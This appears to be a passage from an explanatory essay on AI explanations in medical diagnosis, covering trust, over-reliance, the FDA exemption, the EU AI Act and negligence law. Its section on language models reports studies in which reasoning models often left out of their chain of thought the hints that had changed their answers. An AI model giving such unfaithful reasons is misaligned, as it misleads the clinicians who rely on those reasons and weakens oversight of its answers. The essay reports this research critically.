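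But the doctor has to be an expert in whatever the explanation shows. Jabbour's clinicians had plenty of general medical training, and it wasn't enough. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* describes an experiment in which 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four of them improved with the explanations, but 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

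The task matters too. The lay people had only two options, so anyone who realised the model was wrong knew the right answer. A family doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease still has to work out which of hundreds of skin conditions the patient has. An explanation could help her spot the error without making her final diagnosis more accurate.

The format of the explanation seems to matter little. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that weight the inputs, show similar cases or describe what would change the prediction. Two studies in Jackson's review also compared explanations of individual predictions and found no difference in performance. However, Spitzer's list of five diagnoses suggests that some formats can do harm.

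A better guide may be whether the doctor can check the explanation against the image, and whether that check helps her decide between diagnoses. None of these experiments varied this directly, but it fits many of their results. An annotation on a brain scan shows the doctor where to look for blood, and if she finds it, she has her diagnosis. Colour over the bones of an X-ray shows that something is wrong with the model, but doesn't help her decide whether the patient has pneumonia. The lay people could see for themselves that the two halves of the mole didn't match, but a harmless mole can look that way too.

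The flu explanation is more like the mole case than the brain scan case. The doctor can easily confirm that her patient is sneezing and has a headache, but she would find the same symptoms if he had a cold.

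## Why can a plausible explanation win trust it has not earned?

A doctor who confirms that her patient is sneezing may feel that she has checked the diagnosis, when she has checked only a symptom the AI highlighted. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people make this mistake, some specific to explanations and others that would affect trust in any medical software.

### Ersatz understanding

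A post hoc explanation offers a rationale that may not be the actual reason for the prediction. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article in *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that such an explanation teaches users little about the black box but leaves them with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand it better.

In the flu example, a doctor might use the weight beside "headache" to work out what the model would predict without the headache. She would get the wrong answer, but nothing on the screen would alert her to the error, so she could go on believing that she understood the model.

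Babic and colleagues add that people tend to build misleading stories out of explanations, a habit known as the narrative fallacy, and that a simple rationale can make them overconfident. Their article is an argument and includes no experiment. They accept that researchers can reasonably use rough explanations to form hypotheses that they then test, and they do not extend their criticism to interpretable models, where the explanation is the calculation itself.

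### Filling in the gap

A doctor reading a model's explanation may supply the medical reasoning herself and credit it to the model. A radiologist who sees pneumonia under the colours of a heat map will naturally assume that the model recognised it too, although the map shows only where the model responded. Similarly, a doctor who sees "headache" in green may assume that the model weighed the headache as she would.

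This makes an explanation especially convincing when the doctor and the model make the same mistake. Suppose the 84-year-old man has some other virus. His doctor suspects flu because he is sneezing and has a headache, and the model predicts flu from the same two symptoms. Their agreement feels like a second opinion, though both rely on the same misleading facts. Investigating only predictions with surprising highlights would not help much either. In the first column of the earlier table, 170 of the 200 wrong flu predictions came with plausible highlights, so the doctor would miss 85% of these errors.

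Many clinicians want explanations that match their own reasoning. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven of the 14 clinicians wanted explanations that fit their own mental model. Clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of software that flags high-risk patients in HIV care, said their trust would depend partly on seeing that the software was in line with clinical reasoning. This is a sensible way to try out a new tool, and a consultant might judge a trainee similarly, but a tool that always matched the doctor's reasoning could never correct her.

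Some people supply a justification themselves even when the explanation makes no medical sense. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which many participants did not notice that two explanations prioritized opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants said "the model must know something I don't". They had noticed the strange reason, as the flu caption requires, but took it as a sign that the model knew more than they did.

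The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links time pressure and explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring to over-reliance and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. These problems appeared in three of 11 studies in which clinicians' trust otherwise matched the AI's competence fairly well. In one of those three, explanations also made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, so explanations can help on average and still reassure some people too much.

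### Reasons with no content

Sometimes a reason may persuade people even when it explains nothing. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes a classic 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the request was small, people agreed more often if the person added "because I have to make copies", which was equally true of everyone else in the queue, and this worked about as well as a real reason. When the person had many pages to copy, the empty reason made no difference. That limit is encouraging for medicine, since a doctor has more at stake than a short wait.

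*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), a newer experiment by Ding and colleagues that Lack and colleagues cite, found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Trust fell among people who checked the citations, but few people may bother to check. According to Lack and colleagues, fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click on a link to verify them. A doctor can at least look up a citation, but a green label on "headache" gives her nothing to look up.

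Explanations may affect trust less when people already know the disease. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, showed 750 healthy people a video of a simulated chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot gave one of three kinds of explanation or none. For migraine, the kind of explanation made no detectable difference to trust (p = 0.65). For temporal arteritis, the difference came closer to statistical significance but did not reach it (p = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations matter little when people know the disease and more when they don't, though their results support the first claim better than the second. Flu is as familiar as migraine, so listing its symptoms may add less trust than explaining an unfamiliar disease would.

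### Seeing the whole formula

If false understanding were the only problem, a fully transparent model should solve it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula was hidden from the others. It used only these two facts for some people and eight for others.

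People who saw the two-fact formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand it. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and seeing a formula made people worse at correcting a large mistake. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars to the predicted price, because the formula ignored how odd the layout was. People who had seen the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who hadn't.

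The effect depended on how the researchers set up the task:

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning that the layout was unusual | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

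Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. The fourth experiment supports this, since a short warning about the layout removed the effect. The same experiment counts against their other suspicion, that people who could work out the model's price became attached to it, because the effect appeared even though no one was asked to work out the price.

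Ghassemi has used this study to argue that transparency can make doctors less alert to errors. The evidence is only suggestive, because the participants were not doctors and the researchers tested one kind of model on one task. The flu picture also has much less to read than a formula with eight weights. Still, a doctor busy judging its three coloured symptoms could easily overlook that fever and cough are missing.

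### Familiar screens and trusted colleagues

Clinicians trust a model partly for reasons unrelated to how it reached a prediction. For *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to rate their trust in AI systems described in 16 short scenarios, which varied in eight ways. A familiar interface had the largest reported effect on trust (0.71), followed by agreement among the team (0.64) and explainability (0.63). The system's stated accuracy had an effect of only 0.10.

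Explanations therefore raised trust about six times as much as accuracy did. That ratio depends on how the scenarios were written, though, because a small change in stated accuracy would naturally matter less than a large change in the interface. Ríos-Díaz also reports that social and procedural cues made up 80.3% of the total effect, against 19.7% for cues about outcomes. But five of the eight cues were social or procedural, so they would have made up 62.5% even if every cue had mattered equally.

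Professionals answer differently when researchers ask them directly. The Spanish professionals in Cadena-Yanez and colleagues' study ranked clinical validation above explainability. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study about heart software, 10 of 11 professionals named validity as a condition for trust, and five wanted their colleagues to trust and use the software.

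People may know that accuracy should matter most and still respond more to other things. But Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* describes a *JAMA Network Open* study in which accuracy did matter most to US adults who repeatedly chose between two imaginary medical visits. An accuracy figure is probably easier to use when there is another to compare it with, and a doctor who sees "87% accurate" for the only flu model on her ward has no other figure.

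Trusting a model because colleagues trust it is reasonable if some of them have tested it. If each of them is relying on the others, their agreement adds no evidence. The heart interviews show this problem on a small scale. Eight of the 20 patients said they would trust the software if their doctor did, while three said the software could help them trust their doctor's diagnosis.

All this evidence concerns what people say about trust, which can differ from what they do. In research described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of Ghassemi's 2020 talk, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, yet it influenced their decisions just as much. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 paper that Ghassemi co-wrote on the same subject, acknowledges that it used only eight cases and relatively inexperienced physicians. A study of 223 dermatologists, cited in *Evaluating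 Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), found that their stated trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI.

### Why experience may not correct the mistake

Unearned trust would be less dangerous if people lost it as they used a system. Lack and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine that makes coffee on schedule only half the time, whose owner would soon stop relying on it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn in the same way that a medical AI is faulty. The AI gave no explanations, so the experiments show what can happen once physicians trust a system for any reason.

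In the first experiment, each of 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to 60 imaginary patients, and learned after each decision whether the patient recovered. The AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

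| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and ended up believing them, and their own treatment decisions may have helped to mislead them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would typically see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only 14 of the 30 others. The labels would look correct, although the only real difference was that more patients in the first group had received the drug. To discover the error, the physician would have had to compare treated patients across the two groups.

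The second experiment is closer to treating flu. Most healthy people recover from flu or a cold within a week, with or without an antiviral. A doctor who prescribes one whenever the model predicts flu will see nearly all these patients get better, including those who never had flu. She can learn almost nothing about the model's accuracy from their recovery, so she needs swab results to check its predictions.

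Vinas and colleagues asked only the first group how reliable they thought the AI was. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who gave higher ratings did not follow the labels significantly more than the others.

The task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, and they may have assumed it had. In ordinary practice, a physician who trusts a well-tested classification more than her impressions of 60 patients is often right. The experiments show that a doctor's experience with a model is a weak substitute for testing it, even when she learns every patient's outcome.

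### Written reasons from language models

A language model can explain a diagnosis in full sentences, which are easier to follow than symptoms marked in colour. Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These steps influence the answer because each piece of text a model produces depends on the text before it, and Lack and colleagues accept that the steps can make the answer more accurate. But the steps may leave out other things that influenced the answer.

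Suppose the notes on the 84-year-old man include "nurse suspects flu". A language model might answer "flu" because of that remark and still write that sneezing and headache point to influenza. It has learned from medical writing, in which doctors justify diagnoses with symptoms and rarely with a nurse's guess, so it is likely to write a textbook justification whatever produced its answer. If the model gives its answer before its reasons, the reasons cannot have contributed to the answer. The doctor may also never see the model's original reasoning steps, because some products hide them or show a summary written by a smaller model.

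Deleting the nurse's remark and running the model again would show whether the remark had mattered. Direct tests like this on medical cases are scarce, but *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) provides related evidence. Four experienced specialists compared pairs of written explanations for 50 patient episodes. One explanation in each pair was based on a new method of analysing the model and the other on an established attribution method. By majority vote, the specialists preferred the medical reasoning in the new method's text in 39 episodes and in the other text in four. They then saw the analyses behind the texts and judged which text was more faithful to its analysis. That vote was tied in 42 episodes. An explanation's medical reasoning could therefore seem much better without the explanation being noticeably more faithful. This part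 of the study did not test how well the analyses described the model.

Lack and colleagues cite two more direct tests from 2025, both using general exam questions. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to the questions, then checked whether a model that used a hint mentioned it in its chain of thought. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Chua and Evans used different hints in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. R1 acknowledged the influence of such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. Training a model to reason therefore seems to help, but R1 still often left out something that had changed its answer. These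 models are now old, and their figures may not apply to current ones.

Lack and colleagues also explain why such text might be persuasive. Sentences such as "I initially assumed this, but on reflection" resemble a person thinking, so the software seems able to take over a difficult judgment. They don't think this resemblance alone makes people defer to it, since people wouldn't ask just anyone who can think to calculate a drug dose. People defer when they also believe the software knows more than they do. They may then assume that a model that detects pneumonia well is good at diagnosis in general.

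The argument is plausible, but Lack and colleagues report no experiment of their own. They conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. That goes further than the evidence, because the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment did better with step-by-step reasons than with short answers. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) supports the narrower worry that written explanations can lead people to rely on an AI too much, as they did for 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays with an AI's help. Adding heat maps to the text reduced this overreliance.

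In some products, one system writes the explanation for another system's prediction. GPT-4V did this in the skin experiments by Xu and colleagues. It had the photograph and the diagnosis but not the other model's calculation, so its explanation could match that model's reasons only by luck.

Developers can instead give the language model a set of SHAP values to put into words. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* cites a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians rated clinician-friendly explanations higher for trust and usability than raw SHAP charts. Text based on SHAP values can at least match them accurately, but it can also hide their weaknesses. If the values change from one run to the next, the doctor will get a different but equally readable explanation each time.

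People can also design explanations to mislead on purpose, since an explanation may serve to persuade or deceive as well as to inform.

### The cost of too little trust

A doctor who responded by ignoring AI would harm patients too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources, and the difference was not statistically significant. The language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians with access gained almost none of that advantage. Some may have rejected its good answers, and others may have asked it poor questions. Similarly, the people pricing apartments would have done better on average to accept the model's prices than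 to adjust them.

Missing or confusing reasons can make doctors more likely to reject correct advice. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study of physicians who had tried a decision-support system, those who could no longer follow its rationale often returned to their own assessment. In a Romanian survey, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, 87.8% of respondents said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they couldn't verify the reasoning behind it. Anyone who followed that rule would reject many correct recommendations from accurate systems whose reasoning can't be checked. An explanation could prevent some of these rejections by making the doctor willing to consider the advice.

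*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* suggests that good explanations may partly make up for trust a system has lost by being unreliable. That would be useful if doctors had overreacted to one mistake, as people often do with software. But if the system really is unreliable, doctors are right to distrust it, and restoring their trust puts patients at risk.

The best evidence for explanations here comes from the review by Jackson and colleagues, which reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. The review also found that experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less than junior ones did, who have more to gain from its help. But individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A doctor may therefore trust a model about the right amount overall and still trust the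 wrong predictions.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones could lower it or have no effect. A badly written explanation can therefore make clinicians trust a correct diagnosis less than they should. If the 84-year-old man has flu, a clear display can help him by persuading a sceptical doctor to give him an antiviral promptly. But the man in the next bed may have bacterial pneumonia, and an equally clear display could persuade her that he has flu too.

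## What do the law and professional duty require?

In the United States, software that gives a doctor reasons may avoid regulation as a medical device. In the European Union, developers of high-risk software will have to make its output interpretable, though they can choose how. Under both systems, the doctor is still responsible for the treatment she gives.

### The American exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include diagnostic software. In December 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of that category in the 21st Century Cures Act. The software must meet four conditions:

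- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or published studies.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, so software for patients does not qualify.
- Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

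These conditions are law, but FDA's guidance on them, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), is not binding. It explains how the agency interprets the conditions, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways. FDA still listed this version as final in September.

For the independent review, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the doctor:

- its purpose, and the users and patients it is meant for;
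- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant and how to obtain them;
- a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom its performance is untested or varies widely;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

A highlight could contribute to the last item. The other three describe the model as a whole and would be the same for every patient.

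The FDA gives an example of software that fails. The software suggests what to do after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Doctors know its purpose, intended patients and overall performance, but not which information it takes from the record, whether the developers tested it on separate and suitably varied data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

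### Would the flu picture qualify?

Suppose a company sells the flu model to hospitals with the picture as its entire display.

| Condition | Does the flu tool meet it? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Yes | Settled by the statute |
| Medical information | Yes for symptoms and age, probably for weight | Mostly settled, but FDA expects accepted sources to support each input's relevance |
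| Supports a professional | Doubtful if it shows only "flu" | FDA's interpretation |
| Independent review | Probably not with the picture alone | FDA's interpretation |

The single diagnosis is a problem because FDA does not regard software that gives a specific diagnostic output as merely supporting a professional. Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives one option because only one is clinically appropriate is still a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. One example is software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest several diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Symptoms alone rarely make other viruses highly improbable, so listing several diagnoses would be legally safer for the company. It might not be safer for patients, because when GPT-4 gave a list, the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment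 often followed its first choice even when it was wrong.

The picture also lacks most of what the FDA recommends for independent review. It would fix one fault of the mammogram software by showing which variables influenced the prediction, but the company would still have to list all five inputs and describe its validation studies.

The FDA does not specify an explanation method or a test of whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its output. A company might therefore offer an unfaithful highlight as its account of the key variables. There is a good argument against this under the statute, because a doctor who sees the wrong reasons has not reviewed the basis for the recommendation. It is uncertain how a court would treat that argument.

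Software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails FDA's condition that a doctor can independently review its recommendations, because she is unlikely to have time. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, however good its explanations are. A flu tool for routine consultations would avoid this problem, but one meant for patients like the 84-year-old man, who needs an antiviral promptly if he has flu, is harder to classify. National Law Review noted that the 2026 revision removed most, but not all, of the language that made urgent software automatically fail the condition about supporting a professional as well. FDA deleted a leftover reference in its correction of 29 January, but several of its examples still mention urgency under both conditions.

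A tool that fails the test comes under FDA oversight but is not banned, and that oversight need not involve a clinical trial. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most medical AI devices had reached the market, usually without a trial, through a route that requires substantial equivalence to a device already on sale.

### Transparency and oversight in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Diagnostic software usually needs one under EU device law, so the flu tool would probably be high-risk.

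Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough that its users can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

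A highlight is one possible way to help a doctor interpret a prediction, but the Act does not prescribe heat maps, SHAP or any other method, as Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out in a review also called *Explainable AI in Healthcare*. A highlight would also not be enough, because it does not tell a doctor that the model performs worse in older patients, a limitation she needs to know about.

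These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, they will apply to high-risk medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some decisions about access to public services.

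Some hospitals may wait longer, because if the company lawfully sells its first copy of the flu tool before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's duties, which could change what Articles 13 and 14 require of medical devices.

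### Can the patient demand an explanation?

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which, as Giorgetti and colleagues note, leaves out most medical AI.

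The 84-year-old man would probably have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of his diagnosis. He might have one if the emergency department had used the same model to decide how urgently to see him, because Annex III includes emergency triage. Even then, the right may have little practical effect before December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself.

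Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Where the law allows such decisions, people can generally demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, interprets the AI Act's right to an explanation as applying only where these provisions do not already give one.

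The leading ruling on what such an explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (EU Court of Justice, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR's definition should also govern the AI Act.

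The words "actually applied" appear to rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In the worked example, a patient should therefore get the prediction from rerunning the model without the headache, not one calculated from the displayed weights.

It is less clear whether any of this applies to an ordinary diagnosis. A doctor who examines the patient and decides for herself has not left the decision to a machine. But in the *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue by analogy that a doctor who accepts every flu prediction has left the decision to the model. Both rulings concerned credit, so how they apply to medicine is open to interpretation.

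### Following or overriding the model

Negligence law compensates patients who are harmed when a doctor's care falls below an acceptable standard. The details vary between countries and American states, but courts broadly ask what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same circumstances. In England, doctors usually have a defence if they followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, provided the practice is logically defensible.

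That standard still applies when a doctor has a model's advice. Suppose the model predicts flu for the 84-year-old man, and his doctor stops looking for bacterial pneumonia, but he has it. If a competent colleague would have kept looking, the doctor has a poor defence in saying that the model predicted flu and highlighted his sneezing. Now suppose he does have flu, but the doctor dismisses the prediction and doesn't order a swab. Overriding the model is not negligent in itself, but failing to order the swab may be, and the hospital's records will show that she had a warning.

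In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that the legal standard of care encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. A doctor who gives standard care is fairly safe legally whatever the model advises, but following unusual advice is a legal risk even if the model is usually right. But the standard can change, and if most competent doctors come to rely on a well-tested model, ignoring it could become riskier than using it.

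Experiments suggest that jurors consider the software's advice as well as the standard of care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting the advice.

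In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 US adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When an AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the AI had found it. For lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. An AI that agreed with the radiologist did not significantly reduce blame compared with no AI.

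These participants read short descriptions and answered alone, without the evidence, legal instructions and discussion of a real trial. Neither experiment tested whether an explanation changes the verdict. Still, a doctor who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to accept a positive prediction even when she disagrees with it, which is the opposite of what laws on independent review and oversight are meant to encourage.

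In such a case, a highlight might help the doctor show that she had considered the prediction carefully. But if the highlight showed "no fatigue" as evidence against flu in a patient she had recorded as exhausted, the patient's lawyer could ask why she hadn't noticed the contradiction.

### What doctors should be able to say

Professional bodies mostly expect doctors to explain their own decisions. The US Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, advised in 2024 guidance that a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be ready to give a rationale. Following the recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should record why. Britain's General Medical Council likewise holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

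The doctor of the 84-year-old man could meet this expectation by giving the same reasons she would give a colleague, without describing how the model works. She should also be able to tell the patient that she used a model and how much it influenced her.

A doctor might sincerely tell a patient or a court that she had relied on her own judgment and be wrong. Giorgetti and colleagues cite an experiment on prescribing in which doctors' reports of how much an explanation had influenced them did not match its actual influence.

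The American Medical Association went further in June 2025, when it called for clinical AI whose explanations doctors can interpret and act on. It wants an independent body, not the developer, to decide whether a tool is explainable. The same policy warns against treating explainability as a substitute for other evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as clinical trials.

### Should the law demand explanations?

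Babic and colleagues think regulators should not make explainability a condition of selling medical AI. Since explanations can create a false sense of understanding, they want regulators to examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to emphasize clinical trials more, at least for riskier devices. Doctors already prescribe many drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them, because they trust the FDA's review.

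They also warn that a rule requiring explanations would favour models that are easy to approximate. The loss of accuracy may be small for simple patient records but could be larger for scans or genetic data. They do not accept that post hoc explanations make it easier to find out who was responsible for a mistake, since an inaccurate account of the model could mislead an investigator.

The American exemption could encourage this problem. A company that persuades FDA that doctors can review its recommendations avoids device regulation, so it has a financial reason to produce a convincing display. FDA's advice to disclose validation results reduces the danger, but it doesn't require the company to run a good study.

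The main reply is that a doctor who can't see a model's reasons can't really oversee it. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that the oversight in Article 14 requires some explainability. Without explainability, a hospital could record that a doctor made the decision when she had only approved the model's. Testing doesn't fully answer this concern, because even a well-tested model will be wrong about some patients.

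The reply is persuasive about access to information but less persuasive about highlights, which don't show what information the model lacked or which patients it often gets wrong. Babic and colleagues also accept that some decisions need interpretable models, even if they are somewhat less accurate. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to allocate scarce dialysis machines, fairness would require rules that everyone could see in advance.

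Regulators could take both arguments seriously by testing whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this for the AI Act, and the FDA already says some developers may need to run usability tests to show that doctors can review a recommendation independently. If those tests included wrong flu predictions with sensible highlights, they would show whether doctors could reject such predictions.

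## What would give a doctor better grounds?

Suppose the flu display also showed that 63 of the model's last 100 flu predictions for patients over 65 at this hospital were correct. The doctor could not have worked that out from the coloured symptoms. Producing this information takes more work than highlighting symptoms, because somebody has to follow up the patients and count the correct predictions.

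### Tests on similar patients

A doctor can conclude little from a good test result without knowing who the patients were. *A Clinical Diagnostic Model for Predicting Influenza among Young Adult Military Personnel* studied people in Singapore with fever and respiratory illness. Those with flu were more likely than the others to have a runny nose, and cough did not help to predict flu. Earlier research had suggested the opposite about both symptoms. A model trained on these patients could easily mislead a doctor treating an 84-year-old.

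Variety among the test patients also matters. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that models usually separate sick from healthy people less well in groups of similar people. A flu model tested on adults of all ages may do well partly because age helps it tell who has flu, and then do worse on a ward where everyone is old.

The doctor should also consider the season, and even the month, because a flu prediction is more likely to be right when more patients have flu. *Classification and Regression Tree (CART) analysis to predict influenza* describes a simple decision tree that detects 84% of flu cases and correctly rules out flu in 48% of patients without it. Its flu predictions are right 52% of the time when 40% of patients have flu, but less than 2% of the time when only 1% do. In the study, the share of patients with flu rose from under 3% in January to 23%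 in March of the same winter.

A doctor can also compare a program's performance with that of specialists. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) discuss IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease. Its developers decided in advance that it had to detect more than 75% of cases. Eye specialists detect between 33% and 73% under similar conditions, so a clinic can tell what it would gain. McCradden and colleagues, who include London, also ask for results for subgroups and a plan for monitoring.

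A widely used sepsis model shows how much one product can vary between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had already adjusted the model to its own past patients. The model gives a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated the score at which each system would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

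| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would raise an alarm only in Michigan. The model did worse at the two health systems that treat only the most complex patients.

The result also depends on what researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the same product had an AUC of 0.86 when evaluated by whole hospital stay and 0.62 when evaluated by individual prediction. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences when answering alerts one at a time.

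A hospital has to keep testing a model after installing it, and it has to find true cases without relying on the model. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients whose doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they could not count untreated cases that the model missed. Some alerts may also have prompted those orders, which would make the model look better than it was. The same problem would arise with flu if doctors swabbed only the patients the model flagged. The hospital would also need to swab a random sample of the other patients, and repeat this every season.

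### Did patients do better?

Few AI products have evidence on how they affect patients. HealthDay reports that an analysis of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices found only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial. Three studies measured outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports one of the largest trials of a language model in ordinary care, which took place in Kenya in 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients without a doctor present, to work with or without AI Consult, a program that used GPT-4o to check their notes. Specialists who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the officer had used the program.

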